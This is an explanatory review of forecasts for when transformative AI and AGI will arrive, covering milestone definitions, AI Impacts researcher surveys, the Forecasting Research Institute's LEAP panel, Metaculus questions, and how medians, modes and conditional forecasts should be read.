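# Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and the evidence behind them

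## What the forecasts are about and how to read them

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do most of the work people do, or will change society as deeply as farming and industry did. As of late 2026, published dates range from 2027 to 2050 and later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND.

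Some of that spread is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Forecasts also differ because forecasters are predicting different events, or because one gives the most likely year and another gives the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. In a single survey, the answers to two different questions were 2047 and 2116.

### Three abilities

Researchers usually assume that transformative AI would need to learn new domains, build its own representations and generalise beyond its training data. These abilities are easier to define once the reader knows how developers make a model.

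A model is a very large collection of numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, an algorithm works through many examples, called the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the model's output closer to the right one. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, says training uses data (largely text from the internet), algorithms, and compute, meaning the chips that do the work. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to favour those that earn a reward. This works best where success is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. After training, the numbers usually stay fixed until the developer trains the model again.

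**Learning a new domain** means becoming competent in an unfamiliar field by working in it. A bookkeeper who moves from a shipping firm to a hospital spends the first few months learning the billing codes and the insurers' habits. Similarly, a coding model would start work in a company's private programming language, which was not in its training data, and after some weeks write it as well as the staff do. Models can do part of this by reading the manual as part of their input, but they lose what they work out along the way unless they write it to a file or a developer trains them on it. Continual learning means keeping and building on such lessons without a new training run.

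**Building one's own representations** means forming an internal description of how something is put together that can be used to answer new questions. After a month of walking around a new town, for example, a person has a rough mental map of it and can find a shortcut they have never taken. Similarly, an AI model trained only on written lists of moves from a board game has built a representation of the board if its internal numbers track which piece is on which square, but not if it has learned only which moves tend to follow which.

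**Generalising beyond training data** means solving problems that differ in kind from the training examples. When a driver who learned on dry roads first meets ice, they may work out from how tyres grip that braking hard will make things worse. A model trained on published proofs would show the same ability if it proved a theorem using a construction found in none of them. Whether a problem differs in kind is a matter of judgement, because almost any problem resembles something in a body of text the size of the internet.

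Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. If a benchmark's answers have leaked into a model's training data, the benchmark measures memory. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that researchers keep some test questions private for this reason, though Sarma and colleagues note evidence of leaks across widely used benchmarks. Keeping questions private solves only part of the problem, because the training data may still include thousands of similar ones.

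### Dating an outcome and dating an ability

Most forecasters date outcomes that they think depend on these abilities, such as a company being able to do without its programmers or machines being able to do every job, rather than the abilities themselves. People can more or less agree on whether such an outcome has happened, but there is no agreed test for building representations well enough. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) cites a partial exception by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. That comes close to a date for learning new domains, though Patel has since moved to earlier dates. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured abilities without dating them. According to Sarma and colleagues, they scored models across ten domains of human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the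 standard, and gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, 57 percent, with long-term memory among its worst gaps.

Inferring outcomes from abilities requires an argument, which can be wrong in either direction. An ability can exist for years before it has much effect. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is widely used in products and workplaces; and it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between such stages have varied widely in the past. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

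An outcome such as automated AI research can also arrive without an ability that seems necessary for it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, names continual learning and data efficiency (learning from few examples) as the two most plausible limits of current methods. He would not be surprised if progress so far covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, but he doubts that automating AI research requires either ability. A developer could pool the experience of all the deployed copies of a model, which might make up for slow learning from each example. Large stores of files, regular retraining and quickly built practice environments might substitute for continual learning. Kokotajlo expects the missing abilities to follow soon after AI speeds up research in this way.

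This is conjecture, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, but it explains how someone can expect expert-level AI within a few years while accepting that today's models lack something people have.

### The milestones

Most of the published dates are for one of seven milestones. The last column of the table is a judgement about the definitions, and people argue most over the entry for AI researchers.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Could it come without all three abilities? |
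|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy and society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes, in principle: the definition names an effect and no ability |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Hardly: "every task" includes unfamiliar ones |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Every occupation could be fully automated | Hardly: many occupations consist largely of new problems |
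| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches capable people across most cognitive work; each forecaster draws the line differently | Depends on the line |
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Probably |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Disputed |
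| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task | No, on the usual reading: learning new skills is one of the tasks |

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016, and later modellers often quantified his definition, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord uses the term differently, to mean AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. When a reader of Ord's essay objected that people would argue for years over whether AI had met this threshold, Ord replied that crisp definitions have a drawback too. For example, the date when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs depends on how hard the last one percent is, including jobs reserved for humans for reasons of legal responsibility, and that has little to do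 with how long people have to prepare.

The same trade-off affects AGI. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work counts or how much is "most". Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, needs checkable conditions and uses four. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises them as too strict because they include robotics, and too loose because they omit long stretches of independent work and new scientific insight. A model could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the need for checkable conditions makes the dates on such platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

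HLMI has been defined in two ways. The older definition, which Sarma and colleagues give in their chapter on definitions, is systems that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Language models drafted their text and human researchers checked it. The 2047 date comes from a survey question about every task, which is a much higher bar.

The same survey's much later date for FAOL is harder to explain, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought the questions through. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment, which they take FAOL to require. That explanation fits poorly with the wording the AI Futures Project gives for FAOL, "all human occupations becoming fully automatable", which is about whether occupations can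 be automated, whether or not anyone automates them.

AC and SAR are tests of preference. A company passes the AC test when it would rather lose its programmers than its AI, even if those programmers still do useful work. Programming has abundant training examples and results that can be checked quickly, so a model might reach AC even if it is only modestly good at unfamiliar problems. SAR also requires what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which means setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo's substitutes look less secure here than they do for coding because training data can't include the results of experiments nobody has run.

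### Median, most likely year and the long tail

A forecaster who names one year is usually summarizing a probability distribution, which spreads the chance of arrival over all future years. F(t) is the chance that the milestone has arrived by time t. The median is the date when F(t) reaches 50 percent. The mode, or modal year, is the most likely year, the one in which F(t) rises most. An 80 percent interval runs from the date when F(t) reaches 10 percent to the date when it reaches 90 percent.

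These distributions have a long right tail, because a milestone still ahead cannot arrive before today but obstacles can delay it by decades. The chance per year rises to an early peak and then declines slowly. For example, Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC, published with the AI Futures Project's model, gave a 10 percent chance by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085. The median is five years after the first date but more than fifty years before the last. (Lifland has since moved to earlier dates.) With a tail this long, the mode normally falls before the median. The mean is of little use, because even a small chance that the milestone never arrives makes it infinite.

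The best-known case of confusion between the two is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction. The authors later added a note that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives those medians, for AGI, as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 when drafting began in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 two months before publication.

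The scenario is built around 2027, though its authors thought the event would more likely than not come after that year. This may seem odd, but a commenter on Ord's essay compared it to project planning. A job might take four months when planned step by step, but the sensible estimate is six because something unforeseen will go wrong. A scenario resembles the step-by-step plan, which leaves out such delays. Another commenter thought the choice of year imprudent because the public would dismiss the authors once 2027 had passed. Ord shares the worry, writing that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

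Several newspapers, including the Guardian, made a related mistake after the group published its new model at the end of 2025. They compared the old modal year with new median dates, which overstated the delay. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's records.

Ord uses Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for when TED-AI will arrive to show how much information is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single number. The distribution has since moved earlier because of newer evidence. It peaked in 2028, with a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. It gave a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. A government that prepared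 only for the most likely term would have ignored nearly two thirds of the probability.

Forecasters who use a mathematical model often publish both the model's date and their own overall estimate. For example, Lifland's model put AC in late 2030, but Lifland chose a later date, mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

### Conditional forecasts

Some forecasts apply only if a stated condition holds. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts would from then on assume development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with, for example, no government intervention to slow it. They acknowledged that their documentation had previously implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some of them had assumed there would be none. The November dates from Lifland and colleagues similarly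 assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

To turn a forecast of this kind into one about the actual world, a reader has to add a view about slowdowns:

P(by t) = P(by t | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(by t | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. A reader accepts that estimate but thinks a slowdown is 30 percent likely and would cut the chance to 10 percent. The reader's overall figure is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 45 percent. This puts the reader's median date after 2028 and the forecaster's before the end of that year, even though the two agree about the technology.

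An unconditional forecast of when something will happen includes the chance of a slowdown, so its date will tend to be later than that of a forecast that assumes no slowdown. If governments or companies do hold development back and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that would count against an unconditional forecast for the same date, but it would leave the November forecast untested.

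## Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts whose results first appeared in 2014. The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll used the older, easier definition of HLMI, which requires AI to handle most professions, not every task.

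Since 2016 the main source has been the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times with nearly identical questions. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the first three rounds.

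| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years of that eight-year drop were just the time that had passed between the surveys. That analysis put the date at 2059, which later data cleaning changed to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched, the date moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion, so the wider pool of respondents does not seem to be the reason.

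The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The delay matters because the field changes so fast. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited the October 2023 survey as the most recent large one, and even the newest answers are now two years old.

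### From individual answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, one might give HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving within 8 years, a 50 percent chance within 25 and a 90 percent chance within 80. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to the three points, adjusting its shape and scale parameters to find the curve that passes closest to them. The curve starts at zero and rises towards 100 percent. The fitted curve for respondent *i*, Fᵢ(t), estimates the chance that person would give to arrival within t years.

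The aggregate is the average height of all the curves at each point in time:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which the aggregate forecast, F(t), reaches 50 percent. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo people at every task. On average, they gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, about four years after the survey. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the average forecast from 774 researchers reached 10 percent in 2037.

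The fitted curves add information that respondents did not supply. A gamma curve always approaches 100 percent, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a fair chance that the milestone will never arrive. Much of the FAOL result also lies beyond the years that many respondents considered. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set dates, usually no more than 50 years ahead, so their curves are extrapolations by 2116.

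### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts words its timing questions in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents say in how many years the chance of reaching a milestone will be 10, 50 and 90 percent. In the fixed-years form, they say how likely the milestone is within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years.

The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years forms ask about the same distribution, so a person with settled beliefs should give matching answers to both. In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities form put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, around 2040, while those given the fixed-years form put it 34 years away, around 2057. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives a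 combined estimate of 2047.

This effect is larger than the widely noticed 13-year shift between rounds, but it does not explain the shift, because both rounds used both forms. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Researchers' expectations did move, although the survey does not show whether they moved to 2040 or to 2057.

### Every task or every occupation

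The wording of the milestone matters even more. In 2023 the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap was also more than 60 years in the two earlier rounds. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some respondents and the FAOL question to others, so the gap is between two random samples of the same profession, and no individual respondent contradicted themselves in this way. Some respondents may have allowed time for adoption, as Sarma and colleagues suppose, but both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and an instruction to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

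Grace and colleagues point to two other differences. First, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could account for most of the gap only if many researchers expect a disruption severe enough to delay automation by decades. Second, before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The occupations they named most often fell under "Computer and Mathematical", the category that includes their own work. People who have just thought of the hardest case may well give a later date than people who have considered "every task" in the abstract.

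Grace and colleagues do not claim to know why the dates differ. If the preceding questions are responsible, the later date may be the more considered one, because the respondents who gave it had first thought about particular jobs. But asking which occupation would be hardest to automate draws attention to obstacles rather than to what might remove them.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey data and proposed four changes in method. One was to treat the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as asking about the same thing, and to combine the answers. Another was to take the median of the respondents' individual curves at each date instead of the mean. With both changes, the forecast reaches a 50% chance in 2073.

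Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 95, 40 and 15 percent chance of arriving by 2047. The mean is 50 percent, so the mean curve reaches even odds in 2047. The median is 40 percent, so the median curve reaches even odds later. The mean depends on how confident the first researcher is, while the median would be the same if that researcher had said 60 percent.

Neither method is obviously right. Adamczewski had very low confidence that using the median was an improvement and moderate confidence in combining the questions, although both choices have a large effect. Treating 2073 as a corrected version of 2047 would therefore be a mistake. Adamczewski was highly confident that more flexible curves were better than gamma curves, but they made very little difference, which makes extrapolation less of a worry. Adamczewski was most confident about showing the range of individual answers, since a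 single aggregate date does not show how much researchers disagree.

AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about its timing, 44 percent answered "not much", 46 percent "a moderate amount" and 10 percent "a lot".

### Tasks close to the three abilities

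AI Impacts also asks about 39 narrower tasks. In 2023, each respondent estimated when four of them would become feasible, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to, even if nobody has built one yet.

Five of the tasks require abilities close to those that transformative AI is usually thought to need. Beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play and recognising an object after a single view both require learning a new domain from little experience. Translating a newly found language also requires quick learning, along with some internal model of how the language works. Inferring the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it tests whether a system can build representations, and sorting lists longer than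 any in the training data tests whether it can generalise.

In 2023, researchers expected four of these to be feasible by 2033 and the fifth, the virtual world, by 2035.

On a plain reading, two of the five have been met. A current model can write and run a program that sorts a list of almost any length, and models that accept images can pick out an object in new photographs after one labelled example. Neither success shows as much as the survey's designers might have hoped. Sorting programs are common online, so a model that writes one is recalling a method rather than working one out from short examples. The labelled object may have appeared in thousands of training images under another name.

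Whether the other three tasks have been achieved depends on how unfamiliar the material has to be. Atari games are decades old, and people have written a great deal about how to play them. If the virtual world obeys Newton's laws, a model could write the equations from memory after seeing a ball fall. A newly discovered language would be the fairest test of the three, since nobody could have published anything in it beforehand, but such languages are rarely found. The tasks date from 2016, when developers usually trained a system on a narrow set of examples they had chosen. Training on most of the public internet has made several of the tasks easier to pass without the ability they were meant to test.

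For tasks closer to automated AI research, researchers in 2023 gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to download and fine-tune (further train) a language model on its own. Their dates were 2035 for replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper and 2042 for researching and writing one. Researchers' dates for difficult intellectual work have not held up well in mathematics. In the December 2024 round, they put solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, at about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

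Forecasts for individual tasks changed far less than the forecast for the distant, general milestone, which shifted by 13 years. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the even-odds date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Perhaps researchers came to think that the last steps would follow quickly once the easier tasks were done. Or perhaps forecasts of a date several decades away rest on little evidence and shift easily with the mood of the field.

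### Who answers

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92 percent of those who had published at the six venues in the previous year. After a pilot comparing paid and unpaid invitations, it offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 15 percent answered at least one question, and nearly all who started finished the survey.

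A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that the low response rate could bias the results, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk, and that the respondents who had thought least about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction as the whole group, 5 percent. A similarly sized survey that recruited AI researchers in much the same way had a response rate of 4 percent.

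That is a good defence of the survey's findings on risk but a weaker defence of its dates, since people may decline for reasons unrelated to worry. The most useful evidence on dates is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations responded at only 69 percent of the usual rate.

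### The AAAI survey and newer polls

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, reported on a survey in which 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method rather than a date, though people often cite the result as evidence against early dates. A researcher could agree with the majority and still expect AGI by 2032 if they thought someone would find the missing method by 2030. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Someone who thinks of larger models trained on more text could reasonably doubt that scaling will produce AGI while expecting a great deal from reinforcement learning or from models that keep learning in use. The survey shows that most respondents thought something was missing, which fits the usual list of three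 missing abilities, but it doesn't show how long the gap would take to close.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies, but 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

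In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become about ten times faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. Both figures were the same in the 2016 survey. On these estimates, transformative AI, in the sense of rapid economic and social change, could come well after HLMI.

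Expectations were much earlier in a survey from October 2026, though its respondents were not a comparable group. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked staff at the AI company Anthropic and American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030. Ninety-one percent of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

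These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 60 percent likely, all of them might say they expected one. Anthropic's staff work with its models every day and see what is coming next, but they also chose to join a company founded on the expectation of powerful AI, and many have a financial stake in it. Their answers are hard to compare with the 2047 date, which came from a different group, surveyed three years earlier and asked about every task.

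*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on another survey of researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This finding is more relevant to whether governments and companies will let development proceed at full speed than to how soon the technology could arrive.

### What researchers are in a position to know

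AI researchers know which problems have recently been solved and which no method has yet solved. This helps them judge whether a machine will fold laundry in three years. It helps less with forecasting milestones in the 2040s, which also depend on investment, chip supply and politics. Grace and colleagues note that subject experts often forecast poorly even within their own field.

Averaging can make a group of poor forecasters more accurate when their errors are independent, because guesses that are too early offset those that are too late. Framing effects don't cancel out this way. When one wording moves the answers of a random half of the sample towards later dates, a larger sample only measures the shifted average more precisely. The confidence band around the 2023 curve is narrower because AI Impacts had almost four times as many respondents and could estimate their average opinion more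 precisely, although the opinions themselves had not converged.

The surveys are more reliable for comparing answers to the same question across rounds, since a bias that stays constant largely cancels out. They are also good evidence of what the profession regards as possible. Grace makes this argument about risk, because the answers disproved the common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried, but it applies equally to timing. More than a thousand published researchers gave, on average, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so very early dates were not confined to company leaders with a commercial interest.

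Surveys of AI researchers may become less informative. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If they are right, most authors at academic conferences will be judging the pace of progress from models that are no longer the best.

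## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and named individuals

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers in each round, so its forecast dates can change just because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by surveying the same people every month. Sarma and colleagues think this may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

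The institute's project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run in the 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on a public forecasting site, mostly on geopolitical questions.

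Panelists usually give a range as well as a median, and explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three monthly rounds, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Forecasting the panel's verdict

No statistic can show whether AI progress has been "rapid", in the way that energy statistics will eventually show how much electricity AI uses. For such questions, the institute asks panelists to predict how the panel itself will answer when the time comes. It can then poll the panel and score each prediction against the result.

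The first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answers were 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow. In the version they released in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported the 23 percent as the chance of the rapid scenario.

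A predicted vote share differs from a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mistake, and the blogger titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability p. The panelist expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to choose it even if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so the panelist's best answer, s, is the expected share:

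s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A panelist who trusts the panel completely sets a at 100 percent and b at zero, so an answer of 23 percent means they think rapid progress is 23 percent likely. A panelist who sets a at 90 percent and b at 15 percent would give the same answer while thinking rapid progress only 11 percent likely, so the answer alone doesn't show how likely a panelist thinks rapid progress is.

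Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, most of which described the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some answers may therefore be probabilities and others shares, and there is now no way to tell which are which.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the format. He argued that even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can make a useful prediction about everyone else, and that the institute can reward that prediction for accuracy. titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored, but recommended also asking panelists directly how likely they think rapid progress is. That seems right, since it would take only one more question. Karger also pointed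 out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error did not overturn them.

The correction does not address Bouchard's other objection, that respondents had no option slower than the slow scenario, which already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. This may have led respondents to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. A member of the research team replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

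### Wave 8 and the date of 2050

Panelists gave their first dates for AGI in wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
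- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same publication gives a different wording, in which AI has to beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar, because the best person in a profession may be far better than someone at the 90th percentile.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

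The median of 2050 applies only if the panel reaches agreement before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The same calculation gives about 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate sets of answers.

LEAP's date is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts surveys, since their 2047 date for HLMI covers physical work too. One possible reason is that LEAP's definition refers to "every" occupation, as the FAOL question did. LEAP's panel also includes many people from outside computer science, and its question is about when most panelists will agree, which could be some years after a suitable system goes on sale.

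Panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. The last two add up to a 35 percent chance of an impact at least as great as agriculture's, which is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. Yet the experts gave only about a 20 percent chance to AGI by 2039. The two forecasts can be consistent, since AI might transform society before it can do every desk job. But the 35 percent is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, and panelists may not have compared their answers to the two questions.

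The institute had also asked the impact question in wave 1, so it could compare answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. Over nine months, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

Other wave 8 questions concerned the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Experts expected models to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. The median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview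 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Panelists gave the 2050 forecast and their other answers in spring, months before the advances of autumn 2026, especially in mathematics. Later waves have not replaced that forecast. Wave 9, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10, in June and July, covered benefits, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives no new date for AGI.

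If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert in Wave 10 expects advanced economies to be growing by 5 percent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more. Even 10 percent is well short of the tenfold acceleration some modellers use to define transformative AI.

### Metaculus and its bundles of tests

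Metaculus replaces the panel's verdict with a list of tests. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posed its main AGI question. A single system has to pass all four of these:

- **Conversation:** a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a human.
- **Robotics:** assembling a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from instructions written for people.
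- **Knowledge:** an average of at least 90 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic and professional fields.
- **Programming:** a high score on APPS, a collection of coding problems.

A companion question on "weakly general" AI uses an easier set of tests: a text-only Turing test, puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play. Of all these tests, the game comes closest to measuring how well a system learns a new domain, though the system may already have encountered it in training data, as with the Atari games in the AI Impacts survey.

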